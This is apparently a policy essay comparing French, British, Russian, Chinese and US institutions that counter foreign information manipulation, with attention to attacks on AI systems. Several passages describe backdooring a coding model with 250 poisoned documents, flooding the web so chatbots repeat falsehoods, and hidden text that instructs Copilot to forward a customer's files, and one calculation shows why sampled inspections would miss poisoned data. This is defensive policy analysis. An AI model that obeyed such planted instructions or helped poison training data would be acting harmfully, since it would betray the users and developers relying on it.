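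The main obstacle to persuading voters with chatbots is still reaching them. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that, including the difficulty of getting people to talk to a chatbot, persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they concluded that traditional methods were easier to scale up. Their estimate assumes that a campaign must bring voters to its own chatbot. Someone who could slant an assistant that millions of people already consult would avoid that cost. The conversations would be private, so an agency such as VIGINUM, which searches public posts for signs of coordination, would not see them.

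## France and the United Kingdom: one agency or many departments

In 2021 France created VIGINUM, a state service that only looks for foreign propaganda. In *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle*, the agency describes its job as detecting foreign digital interference by analysing publicly accessible content on online platforms. The government deliberately excluded private conversations and kept the mandate narrow to reassure people who feared censorship. Britain spread the same work over seven departments and did not promise a single centre until September 2026.

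### One secretariat, two agencies

ANSSI and VIGINUM both belong to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister and coordinates the ministries on security. ANSSI, created in 2009, protects the government's networks and helps organisations that hackers have attacked. It also sets binding security rules for operators of vital importance, such as electricity companies, and they must report serious incidents to it.

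The French government's *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l'information d'origine étrangère*, its 2026 to 2030 strategy against foreign information manipulation, traces the country's efforts to 2018. That year, the secretariat began coordinating the ministries' work on the problem, and parliament passed a law against manipulating information at elections. In October 2020, a terrorist murdered the schoolteacher Samuel Paty after an online hate campaign against him, and President Emmanuel Macron asked for a task force. A decree of 13 July 2021 replaced the task force with a permanent service, VIGINUM.

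France had already needed both kinds of expertise during the 2017 presidential election. Two days before the runoff, attackers released thousands of emails stolen from Macron's campaign. The campaign said the attackers had mixed in forgeries. ANSSI could investigate the theft, but no service had the job of tracing the accounts that spread the files. Today, the teams responsible for these two tasks answer to the same secretary general.

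ANSSI has more than 600 staff. VIGINUM has about 60, roughly what the government planned for it in 2021, and gets its money through the secretariat's budget. VIGINUM is smaller partly because it does not have to rebuild networks, such as a hospital's, after an attack. But its staff have to cover every foreign campaign aimed at France, including those in its overseas territories.

### Who may persuade and who may only watch

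France divides its work on information into three domains. The foreign ministry runs "influence", meaning open efforts to improve how foreigners see France. One example is its "French Response" account, which answers false stories online and came up in a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The armed forces conduct information operations, including online ones, against adversaries. VIGINUM works in the third domain, countering manipulation, and does not spread messages on the government's behalf.

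In the military domain, France combines the work on networks and persuasion that the United States separates. COMCYBER, the French cyber command, defends military networks and conducts online influence operations, but it may run influence operations only outside French territory.

Keeping VIGINUM away from persuasion protects its credibility. If the people who identify foreign lies also promoted the government's policies, citizens could reasonably suspect that the two jobs had merged. The government admits in the strategy that confusion about the state's role can increase distrust.

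The separation causes problems when one campaign involves several bodies' responsibilities. Suppose foreign accounts accuse French soldiers in Africa of a massacre that did not happen, and the story spreads among voters in Marseille. The armed forces would respond abroad, the foreign ministry would rebut the story and VIGINUM would investigate the accounts reaching France. The government's remedy is a coordination committee led by VIGINUM, which the strategy promises to strengthen, along with a common doctrine for deciding who responds.

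### The four criteria

The 2021 decree defines foreign digital interference by four criteria, and an operation must meet all of them:

1. **Fundamental interests.** The operation could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.
2. **Falsehood.** It makes a claim of fact that is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
3. **Artificial spread.** Somebody spreads the claim, or means to, in a way that is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate.
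4. **Foreign involvement.** A foreign state or a foreign non-state body takes part, directly or indirectly.

The decree, as quoted in an Assemblée nationale record, also requires the spread to occur through an online service that communicates with the public.

VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, has said that the agency acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception, and does not decide whether individual claims are true. According to *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026), the agency is wary of comparisons with George Orwell's Ministry of Truth.

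The rule doesn't fit the decree perfectly, because somebody has to decide whether a claim is manifestly false. The word "manifestly" limits this problem by ruling out disputed claims, and a false statement triggers action only if the other criteria also apply. But the falsity criterion also excludes some deceptive behaviour. If a foreign service used 10,000 bots to promote a genuine leaked document, the behaviour would be plainly artificial but the claim would be true, so VIGINUM could act only by arguing that the campaign as a whole was misleading. The same difficulty arises when bots promote an opinion, which is not a claim of fact.

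Opexnews reports that VIGINUM first describes suspicious patterns quickly, then investigates some in depth and compares them with the criteria. During the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2022, VIGINUM detected about 60 suspicious patterns and concluded that five were foreign digital interference. Many of the rest may have been real manipulation by French people or by foreigners whom nobody could identify.

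### A poisoned model and a home-made deepfake

Three hypothetical cases test the limits of the decree. In one, a stranger plants a backdoor in a French company's coding model by posting 250 documents on public websites. In another, a foreign state publishes millions of false articles so that chatbots will repeat them. In the third, a French political group makes a deepfake of a candidate confessing to a crime and spreads it through automated accounts.

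| Criterion | Backdoor in a coding model | Articles written for chatbots | Domestic deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental interests | Possibly, if government or industry uses the model | Yes, if the stories concern an election or a war | Probably |
| Falsehood | No | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial spread | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign involvement | Only if a foreign sponsor exists | Yes | No |
| Foreign digital interference? | No | Yes | No |

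The backdoor does not qualify because the planted text makes no claim about the world, and 250 documents are not a massive distribution. The case would go to ANSSI, which published security recommendations for generative AI in 2024. ANSSI could advise the developer, but its binding rules apply to operators of vital importance, and an AI developer may not be one. INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI safety, might also help. The secretariat oversees it too, and it brings together specialists from ANSSI and public research laboratories. One secretary general can therefore call on people competent to handle the case, but none of them can order the developer to withdraw the model.

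VIGINUM has already handled something like articles written for chatbots, when it exposed the Pravda network. A case would be harder if a foreign state planted only a few hundred articles and a chatbot repeated them to two million people, because the company's software would do most of the distribution. Lawyers could argue that the decree covers an intention to spread a claim massively, whatever the means. They would also have to show that a chatbot communicates with the public online. French law defines this as sending data at an individual's request, provided the data is not private correspondence. A chatbot's answer could fit that definition, but no court has settled the question for VIGINUM.

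The domestic deepfake fails only the foreign involvement criterion. The government writes in the strategy that its system has neither the purpose nor the mandate to judge national political dynamics. VIGINUM might still examine the deepfake at first, because it cannot know who is behind a network of accounts until it has looked. It would have to stop once it found no foreign involvement, however harmful the video was.

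The 2018 law covers the gap in principle, by letting a judge order platforms to stop spreading a false claim in the three months before a national election. The judge's tests closely resemble VIGINUM's criteria of falsehood and artificial spread, but the source need not be foreign. The judge has 48 hours to decide, so a video that appears on the Friday evening before a Sunday vote could circulate until the polls close. The tests are also strict. In the first case under the law, in 2019, a Paris court refused to have a minister's tweet removed, partly because nobody had shown that its spread was artificial.

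A foreign state can exploit the boundary by working through French people. The decree covers indirect involvement, but VIGINUM would have to detect that involvement. Romanian investigators could not show who had hired all the people behind the TikTok campaign, so an agency bound by the French criteria would have had trouble completing the same case before election day.

### Generative AI in the strategy for 2026 to 2030

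The French government predicts in its strategy that foreign actors will increasingly target AI systems instead of people. They might flood heavily visited parts of the web with slanted text, tailor pages to how AI search tools choose sources, or alter open datasets that developers rely on. These attacks would be cheap, slow to take effect and hard to attribute, and each could go unnoticed.

The government expects search and indexing to be easier targets than the models themselves, since developers ought "in theory" to filter their training data more carefully. Chatbots have linked to Pravda network sites in their answers, which supports this view, but laboratory experiments on poisoning give less reason to trust the filters. The government also thinks the French-speaking web may be more vulnerable than the English-speaking one because it holds less text, so the same amount of propaganda makes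 up a larger share. That reasoning is sound for search results but weaker for training data if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their proportion, as Souly and colleagues found.

This amounts to a clear official description of attacks without intrusion, which makes it hard to argue that France has failed to notice the threat. The measures are more modest than the diagnosis:

- VIGINUM will turn its data laboratory into a centre of excellence on AI and manipulation. The centre will publish tools for journalists and researchers, assess risks, and support ARCOM, the French media regulator, in checking platforms' algorithms.
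- A permanent forum will bring AI companies and platforms together with officials and specialists to exchange warnings.
- France will press for European rules that deal specifically with generative AI, especially during elections.
- A public register will list sites and channels that are plainly vehicles for foreign interference. Journalists, researchers and state bodies such as VIGINUM will assess them independently.

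The register may prove the most useful of these measures for chatbots, although the government mainly intends it to cut off advertising money. A developer could load the list into its search tool and stop citing the sites on it. However, a state-backed list of untrustworthy publications is also the measure most open to abuse by a later government. As safeguards, the government plans to publish its criteria for listing, which include a lack of editorial transparency and participation in coordinated campaigns, and to involve assessors from outside the state.

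The secretariat updated the national cybersecurity strategy in the same period, an official told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. The cybersecurity strategy covers training specialists, helping organisations withstand attacks, obstructing attackers and keeping control of essential technology. The two strategies make different assumptions about secrecy. According to the strategy on manipulation, most national security work depends on confidentiality, while countering manipulation relies largely on public sources and open methods. VIGINUM publishes analyses so that outsiders can check and dispute them, whereas a cyber agency that published a hospital's unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers.

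The two fields also differ in who can report an attack. Victims of a cyberattack have systems to repair and sometimes a legal duty to report. Most people who see a manipulation campaign don't know that anything has happened, so the state must look for it. This is a practical reason to have separate agencies, whichever threat is considered more serious. A poisoned AI model falls into both fields because it has both a victim and an audience. The strategy on manipulation provides for the two fields to work together on training, but it does not settle which agency should take charge of such a case.

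### Does VIGINUM only react?

Critics complain that VIGINUM reacts to campaigns instead of preventing them. Its reports are often detailed and well documented, but they describe operations that have already started. The Pravda network kept publishing on a huge scale after VIGINUM exposed it. By the government's count, Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the imitation American newspapers, has carried out more than 150 operations in two years despite repeated exposure.

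The agency's defenders can point to the municipal elections of March 2026, which VIGINUM and other state services set up a network to protect. The network exposed some interference operations, and a speaker in the Assemblée nationale's *Troisième séance du mardi 24 mars 2026* (2026) said it had proved its effectiveness because attempts to discredit the vote had failed. But those attempts might have failed anyway. VIGINUM also counted 43 attempts at information manipulation linked to the 2024 Paris Olympics over about eighteen months. The Games went ahead without serious disruption, but nobody can say how much VIGINUM's monitoring contributed to that.

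The government accepts in the strategy that such effects are hard to measure, but argues that it must act under uncertainty, as it would with other risks. It also argues that adversaries would not keep repeating and refining these operations if they did not work. The second argument is weak, because contractors who run propaganda campaigns get paid whether or not anyone changes their mind, and they have an incentive to tell their employers that the campaigns succeed.

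Exposure is useful even when the sites stay online. Officials can warn voters about a technique before the next election, platforms can remove the accounts, and prosecutors and diplomats get evidence. VIGINUM cannot take a site down itself, and much of the power it lacks lies outside France. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms. Many platforms are based in Ireland, and a 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice limits the rules France can impose on them. Under the judgment, a country can act against a service based in another member state only in particular cases, and normally only after asking that state to act first.

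VIGINUM therefore has a named duty and the means to notice threats, but it depends on others for legal power. The strategy would widen that duty by creating an academy within VIGINUM by 2027. The academy would train officials, teachers and journalists, and help foreign governments that want a similar service, as France helped Moldova in 2025.

### Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency

The planned academy would bring France closer to the Swedish model, the other one that reformers often cite. Sweden opened its Psychological Defence Agency on 1 January 2022, reviving a Cold War tradition in which a national board prepared the population to resist enemy propaganda. Like VIGINUM, the agency identifies and analyses foreign campaigns, but it puts more emphasis on helping their targets withstand them. It trains municipalities, other public bodies and journalists, and it prepares for war as well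 as for peacetime elections.

The Swedish approach may suit cases where a real grievance and a foreign campaign overlap. In a campaign that began in late 2021, accounts and websites, many of them abroad, claimed that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Some of the anger came from parents in Sweden whose children the authorities had taken into care. An agency could not simply treat those parents as foreign agents, but it could explain the law, warn social workers and show which accounts abroad were inflating the story. The Swedish approach is harder to judge than the French one, because training produces no list of exposed operations to count.

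### Seven British departments

In Britain, the Foreign Office counters manipulation in other countries, and the Home Office leads when the target is the British public. *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), a report by the MPs of the Foreign Affairs Committee, lists five more departments. The technology department handles online safety, the defence ministry contributes the army's 77th Brigade, and the Cabinet Office covers national security and crises. The culture department is responsible for the media and the local government department for elections. The intelligence agencies provide support.

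The division of responsibility between British departments is not always clear. According to the committee, the Home Office leads on hostile information aimed at British audiences. But Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026) records a minister telling an MP who asked about online disinformation in May 2026 that the technology department leads British policy on it. Both statements can be true, since one concerns hostile activity and the other policy, but a police officer or platform with a suspicious network to report might reasonably be unsure which department to contact.

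The nearest British equivalent to VIGINUM's analysts is the technology department's National Security Online Information Team, which monitors information threats, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026). It grew out of the Counter Disinformation Unit, which monitored false claims about the pandemic. The campaign group Big Brother Watch accused that unit of collecting lawful criticism of the government by politicians and journalists. A public decree limits VIGINUM to foreign operations, but the British team began as an administrative arrangement, so outsiders had fewer published rules to hold it to when the complaints came.

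The Defending Democracy Taskforce, chaired by the security minister, is meant to coordinate the departments. Dan Jarvis, then the minister, told the Foreign Affairs Committee in January that the taskforce met regularly and worked with several departments and the police. According to the committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for Security* (2026), he described preparations for the 2026 local elections and an assessment of deepfake detection tools, but withheld operational details on security grounds. A separate unit prepares for election security. The committee objected that this structure protects elections, while foreign campaigns run all year and have many other targets.

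### The case for a single centre

The committee set out in January 2025 to study disinformation overseas. After visits to countries including Romania and Moldova, its members began to ask whether Britain was also doing at home the work it did well abroad. They concluded in March 2026 that no department was in overall charge and that the system seemed to "prioritise discussion and bureaucracy over action".

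Their best example was a group of more than 1,300 X accounts that posed as young Scottish supporters of independence. After President Trump ordered the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites, the accounts began praising Iran's supreme leader, and later went back to Scottish politics. Many stopped posting when the internet went down in Iran. Their posts had received more than 224 million views, although this does not show that anyone was persuaded. X told the committee that it had acted on some of the accounts after media reports and its own checks, neither of which involves a government department.

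The same case would be somewhat hard to judge under the French criteria. The accounts were foreign, fake and numerous, and the break-up of the United Kingdom surely affects the country's fundamental interests. But most of their posts argued for independence, which is an opinion. To apply the criteria, VIGINUM would have to rely on individual false stories or treat the invented Scottish identities as misleading claims of fact.

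The committee's other example is weaker. A researcher found that Reddit posts calling London dangerous or lawless rose from 874 in 2008 to 258,444 in 2024. Reddit grew enormously over those years, though a chart in the committee's report shows the share of such posts rising over four years. Some of the accounts seem to use AI, but nobody knows who runs them, and some Londoners sincerely think their city is dangerous.

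The committee recommended a public-facing National Counter Disinformation Centre, set up by statute and accountable to Parliament, to understand, identify and combat foreign campaigns against Britain. It cited the National Cyber Security Centre as a precedent because that body had brought scattered experts together in 2016 and, in the committee's view, greatly improved the response to cyber threats. *Why the UK Now Needs a National Disinformation Agency*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, had made the same comparison a year earlier.

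The precedent supports bringing experts together better than it supports giving them power. Companies trust the cyber centre partly because they and the government both want hackers kept out, and they are usually free to ignore its advice. People disagree much more about which political messages the state should oppose. The cyber centre is also part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a body that monitored political speech from there would arouse more suspicion. The committee's call for a statute and parliamentary oversight partly addresses this concern. The committee also asked ministers to declassify more examples.

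The government published its reply on 8 June 2026. Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative member of the Foreign Affairs Committee, later said that the government had "only partially agreed" and would consider the idea alongside the Rycroft Review, an independent inquiry into foreign financial interference in British politics led by the former senior civil servant Philip Rycroft. On 16 June the committee's chair, Dame Emily Thornberry, pointed out in the Commons that the review had also recommended a statutory centre. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, answered that he could not promise one but that the government was "looking closely at the suggestion", according to Westminster Brief.

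Doughty could fairly say that the government was doing something. It had sanctioned 96 people and organisations involved in such activity since October 2024, and another 56 in May. These sanctions show that a British department can act without a new centre once it knows whom to punish.

### The National Centre for Information Defence

The government changed its position after Andy Burnham became prime minister. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. He accused Russian agencies of copying the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC, and said the Kremlin spends about £1.3 billion a year on manipulation.

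A mandate to "disrupt" would take Britain further than France. Sophie Williams-Dunning, an analyst at the think tank RUSI, told Martin that VIGINUM has no explicit mandate for disruption and mostly coordinates, detects and exposes. Britain can already impose sanctions, and it has seized web domains and used offensive cyber operations against Islamic State's propaganda. These powers belong to different bodies, including the Foreign Office, the Treasury and the National Cyber Force, and Martin reports that it is unclear which powers the centre would control.

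Britain also has a criminal offence of foreign interference, created by the National Security Act 2023. Prosecutors have found it hard to use because they must prove that a foreign power was behind the conduct. A centre that traced networks well could help them prove this. Britain has ample powers but nobody in charge of finding the cases, while France has a body responsible for finding campaigns that depends on others to act.

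The centre's form will matter as much as its aims. The Cabinet Office is leading the early work, and Williams-Dunning distinguished a unit inside that department from an agency accountable to Parliament. Joe Devanny of King's College London said that a new centre could mean anything from renaming existing teams to a serious rethink. Pryce (2026), in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, welcomed the idea but wanted the centre's role settled quickly. On 19 November, Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) described the remit as still undefined. Chatham House's *In the UK’s fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) argues that the centre will be vital but that Britain should also make better use of what it already has.

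An undefined remit is a political risk as well as an administrative one. In *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, Jankowicz (2026) asks whether the centre can survive accusations of censorship, and compares its task with that of the Disinformation Governance Board, which Jankowicz led at the US Department of Homeland Security in 2022. The department announced the board without explaining clearly what it would do, critics called it a Ministry of Truth, and the department suspended it within weeks. The French decree stated from the start what its service may look at and what it must leave alone, which settled the questions that brought down the American board.

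The centre may have little to do with poisoned AI models. Professional Security's *Foreign disinformation warfare* reports that MPs heard evidence that propagandists are exploiting language models and poisoning them with disinformation, but the committee's main proposal on AI was a place for officials to experiment with AI tools against disinformation. A centre for hostile state disinformation could reasonably investigate false stories planted for chatbots, but a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code would fall outside its announced purpose. Such backdoors would be left to the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which can only advise.

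The government could assign the backdoor case in its National Cyber Action Plan, a strategy for defending the wider economy against state-backed and criminal hackers (Martin, 2026, *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*). Officials first planned to publish it by the end of 2025 and now aim for 9 December 2026.

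## Russia and China: security doctrine that covers content

Russia and China treat hacking and unwelcome news as one security problem, which they call information security. Most Western governments use that phrase to mean little more than computer security, but Russia and China also use it to cover the effect of words and pictures on the people who see them. Their doctrines are the clearest counterexample to the claim that states give nobody responsibility for countering manipulation. Democracies have hesitated to copy them because they treat unwelcome news as a security threat.

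### Networks and minds in one definition

*Russia's armed forces*, published by the Polish research institute OSW, traces the difference between Russian and Western thinking to Russia's military doctrine of 2000. Western strategists thought mainly about cyberspace, while the Russians wrote of an "information space" and stressed the psychological side of the threats there.

The *Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation*, issued by the president in 2016, defines information security as the protection of the individual, society and the state against "internal and external information threats". These threats include computer attacks on critical infrastructure, but also foreign media that publish "biased assessments" of Russian policy, and pressure on young people that erodes traditional values. The doctrine lists both protecting critical infrastructure and neutralising that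 pressure among its aims.

This definition is much broader than the French one, because it does not require falsehood, artificial spread or foreign involvement. An accurate article written by a Russian citizen and read by ten people could count as a threat if it were seen as undermining the country's values.

In June 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group led by Russia and China, signed a treaty that also treats content as a security threat. The *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* lists six main threats. One is cybercrime, which it describes partly as breaking into systems to compromise "integrity, availability and confidentiality". Another is spreading information harmful to another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". An annex includes "distorting the picture" of a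 state's political system or policies in this threat, but does not specify who decides what the true picture is.

The 2009 agreement's signatories also anticipated one AI threat. Under the heading of technological dominance, they listed hidden functions in software supplied to other countries. A foreign AI model with a planted backdoor would fit that description, and an attacker could use the backdoor without having to break in.

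Both documents assign responsibility for content. Signatories of the 2009 agreement had 60 days after it took effect to tell each other which authorities would carry it out. Russia's 2016 doctrine is vaguer, because it lists both houses of parliament, the government, the Security Council, the central bank, the courts and local authorities as parts of one system. But some Russian agencies have specific powers. The Federal Security Service coordinates the defence of critical networks, and the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can have websites blocked.

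Russia has begun to apply the doctrine's language to AI models. In July 2026, President Putin signed a framework law that creates two favoured categories: "sovereign" models, built only from Russian components, and "national" models, which may use open foreign ones. According to *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (Гончарук, 2026), a model must conform to traditional spiritual and moral values to qualify for either category.

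### One Chinese regulator for rumours and training data

China's rules are more detailed than Russia's. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers of AI services to the public to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbid them to incite subversion of state power. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists similar bans for human-like AI services, which may not spread rumours or promote "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

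The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) are less ideological. AI services must add a label that users can see and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must then check what people upload and choose one of three warnings:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform says so.
- If the metadata is silent but the uploader declares AI use, the platform says the content may be AI-generated.
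- If neither applies but the platform finds traces of AI, it says it suspects as much.

A service may omit the visible label at a user's request, but it must keep records for at least six months. Officials can therefore trace some unlabelled material to its maker, which helps them fight fraud but also exposes anonymous satirists.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) enforces much of this. In April 2026 it began a four-month campaign. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists among its targets AI disinformation, content with "harmful values" and the security of the datasets on which companies train models. In the United States these tasks would fall to several agencies or to none. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by September officials had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000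 accounts. These figures come from a state news agency reporting on the state's own work, and they do not show how many of the items were false.

The CAC passes the tests of duty and legal power for training data, but its means of noticing a poisoned dataset are doubtful. A Chinese technical standard of 2024 tells developers to reject a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, and to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand. Those rules suit a search for forbidden opinions, which are fairly common on the web. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the text. Treating that roughly as a share of items, the expected number in a sample is:

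4,000 × 0.0000016 = 0.0064

The inspectors would have less than a 1% chance of seeing even one. Having a single regulator for both content and data does not make a backdoor easier to find unless the regulator looks for one.

### When the state decides what is true

Some of China's enforcement would be popular anywhere, including against hoaxes that a democracy might also prosecute. *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (Global Times, 2026) describes a man named Ma who used AI to make a video of people fleeing as a glass-bottomed tourist bridge collapsed. The bridge was intact, and Ma made the video to gain followers.

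Police used the same power against Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan who had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness at the end of December 2019. They made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. The illness was Covid-19, and Li died of it before the police withdrew the reprimand in March 2020. Officials whose duty was to suppress rumours had suppressed an early warning, either because they could not tell it from a rumour at the time or because they chose not to.

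Russia has deliberately used a clear definition of false information to protect the state's own falsehoods. Eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, parliament made it a crime to spread "knowingly false" information about the armed forces, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Roskomnadzor had already told news outlets to rely on official sources and to stop calling the invasion a war. Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow councillor, was sentenced to seven years in prison for condemning the war at a council meeting.

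The state may also manipulate information itself, and this kind of doctrine gives nobody the job of stopping it. OSW's *The devil is in the details* argues that Russia practised information warfare in both peace and war before the government added it to the 2014 military doctrine. Storm-1516 and the Pravda network do abroad what the 2009 agreement condemns. China's rule on core socialist values is a plausible reason why American testers found DeepSeek's models repeating misleading government narratives so often. The regulator would consider those answers compliant, even though users would see them as a loss of integrity.

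Democracies also run manipulation campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Covid-19 vaccine. Unlike in Russia and China, journalists could publish the story and members of Congress could complain about it. That check works only if the body that polices foreign manipulation cannot silence people who expose their own government's manipulation.

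### The argument at the United Nations

According to McKune's *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2015), written for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Russia introduced a UN resolution on information security in 1998 and proposed a set of principles a year later. The threats listed in the principles included "unauthorized transboundary influence through information". The principles made no progress at the UN, but the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation adopted the ideas, and in September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct to the General Assembly.

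The 2011 code asked states to help curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability, or their "spiritual and cultural environment". It made online rights subject to national law. In January 2015, six governments submitted a softer version that dropped the phrase about the spiritual environment and cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights instead of national law. McKune notes that they quoted mainly the covenant's clause on when states may restrict expression, and did not mention privacy. McKune thought the code might attract more support than before, because Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had made complaints about Western dominance credible.

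Western governments responded by narrowing the subject. In replies to the UN secretary-general during the 2010s, Britain preferred the word "cybersecurity" and objected that "information security" could help legitimise controls on free expression. At a telecommunications conference in Dubai in 2012, the American delegation opposed a treaty article on spam, arguing that spam is content and that regulating it would open the way to regulating political speech. The United States and more than 50 other countries did not sign the treaty.

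In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts, which included Russia, China and the United States, merely "noted" the proposed code, but the group agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under one of them, states should protect the technology supply chain and prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. The experts had thus reached agreement on the Shanghai group's concern about hidden functions, but not on its concern about ideas.

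Part of the gap in Western doctrine is therefore deliberate. If Western diplomats had accepted that a hostile article was a security threat, they would have given Moscow and Beijing an argument for censoring it. The dispute explains less about domestic arrangements, because the First Amendment would have limited American agencies even if Russia had never proposed a code of conduct. The Pentagon separated network operations from persuasion for bureaucratic reasons unrelated to the dispute.

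Western governments also changed their position once they became targets. In 2021 a later UN group, again including Russia and China, expressed concern about states' "covert information campaigns" against other states. The word "covert" mattered because it meant the group was objecting to the concealment, not the message. The group did not name a body to respond to these campaigns.

### CISA and the censorship charge

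The United States had a similar dispute over CISA. During the 2018 and 2020 elections, the agency's staff forwarded reports from state and local officials to social media companies, a practice they called switchboarding. If a county clerk reported a post giving the wrong election date, CISA would pass the report to the platform, which decided what to do. The agency said it neither had nor sought the power to remove posts.

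A wrong election date is an easy case, but the agency also had a team for misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation", which it defined as information based on fact but used out of context to mislead, harm or manipulate. In November 2021 its director, Jen Easterly, called Americans' "cognitive infrastructure" the most critical infrastructure of all. She was talking about helping people to resist falsehoods, not about policing their thoughts. Still, by counting minds as infrastructure, she moved some way towards the definition that Western diplomats were rejecting at the UN.

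Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the federal government in 2022, saying that officials had pressed platforms to suppress lawful posts about the pandemic and the 2020 election. A federal judge in Louisiana barred many agencies from a wide range of contacts with the companies in July 2023. An appeals court narrowed the order but eventually applied it to CISA as well as the White House, the FBI and the health authorities. The Supreme Court suspended the order and later ruled on the case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, on 26 June 2024.

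The justices held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. To get an order governing future conduct, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a particular agency would soon cause a platform to suppress their posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had often used their own judgement, and that some restrictions predated the officials' messages. Contact between the officials and the platforms had also declined by the time of the lawsuit.

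In *Murthy*, the Court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, so the ruling neither approved CISA's work nor found a censorship scheme. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that one plaintiff had standing and that White House pressure on Facebook was probably unconstitutional. Four weeks earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a unanimous Court had confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing speech on their behalf. *Murthy* did not settle where persuasion becomes coercion when the official can also regulate the company.

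The administration settled politically what the Court had left open. Besides the closures of 2025, it used its AI Action Plan in July that year to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation from the agency's AI risk framework. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order is far milder than the Chinese rule because it covers government purchases, not what the public may use. But officials must still decide which answers are neutral, so the government continues to make judgements about truth despite distrust of them. In December 2025 the State Department barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States, accusing them of promoting censorship of Americans.

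### Acting on conduct instead of opinion

Defenders of agencies like VIGINUM reply that a government need not judge opinions, because it can investigate facts such as who runs an account, who pays for it and whether one person controls a thousand accounts. France builds part of this idea into its criteria for foreign interference.

The U.S. Foreign Agents Registration Act requires disclosure but does not ban any argument. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let the government use the act to label three Canadian films on acid rain and nuclear war "political propaganda" because anyone could still show them. In September 2024, the Justice Department seized 32 web domains from a Russian operation that imitated outlets such as the *Washington Post* and Fox News. The department relied on trademark and money-laundering law, so prosecutors did not have to refute the articles.

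In *Murthy*, the lower court had treated a Twitter reporting portal as a channel for White House censorship requests. Barrett found from the record that the exchange began with an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter. Officials may use the same portal to request the removal of an impostor or an opinion, but only a request to remove an opinion requires them to take a political side.

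Deceptive conduct can be hard to identify. Neither anonymity nor coordination proves deception. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and a trade union may ask 10,000 members to post the same slogan on the same morning. Mistaken suspicion about a source can also lead a platform to suppress a story, even without a political motive. In October 2020, after months of general FBI warnings about foreign hack-and-leak operations, Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story based on files from Hunter Biden's laptop. Twitter soon reversed the decision, and the laptop turned out to be genuine.

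These mistakes are reasons to publish the evidence about an account before anyone acts, and to leave true material online with a note about its source. They do not justify the Russian and Chinese approach, which has the same attribution problem and also involves a judgement about values.

The free-speech objection applies much less to attacks aimed at machines. Hidden white text telling Copilot to forward a customer's files is not an argument addressed to a person, and removing a backdoor from a coding model does not restrict anyone's speech. Democracies therefore cannot cite free speech as the reason for leaving responsibility for these cases unassigned. False articles written for chatbots are harder because people can read them too. An official can show that one office in Moscow runs 200 supposedly local newspapers, and AI companies can stop citing them, without anyone ruling on the Kremlin's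 opinions. But if an American blogger sincerely repeats the same story and a chatbot cites the blog, there is no deception about the source to act on.

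## Who should be responsible for which kind of manipulation

Free speech is no reason to ignore impostors or attacks on machines, so governments still have to decide who should deal with them. The table applies the tests of duty, power and means to notice to some of the cases discussed so far.

| Case | Nearest public body | Duty | Power | Means to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model on a classified US network | NSA | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
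| Poisoned commercial model in the US, no foreign sponsor | CISA or NIST | Doubtful | No | No |
| Poisoned training data in China | CAC | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Hidden instructions in a commercial assistant, Britain | NCSC | To advise only | No | Partly |
| Altered hospital records, EU | Data protection and cyber authorities | Yes | Yes | If the hospital notices |
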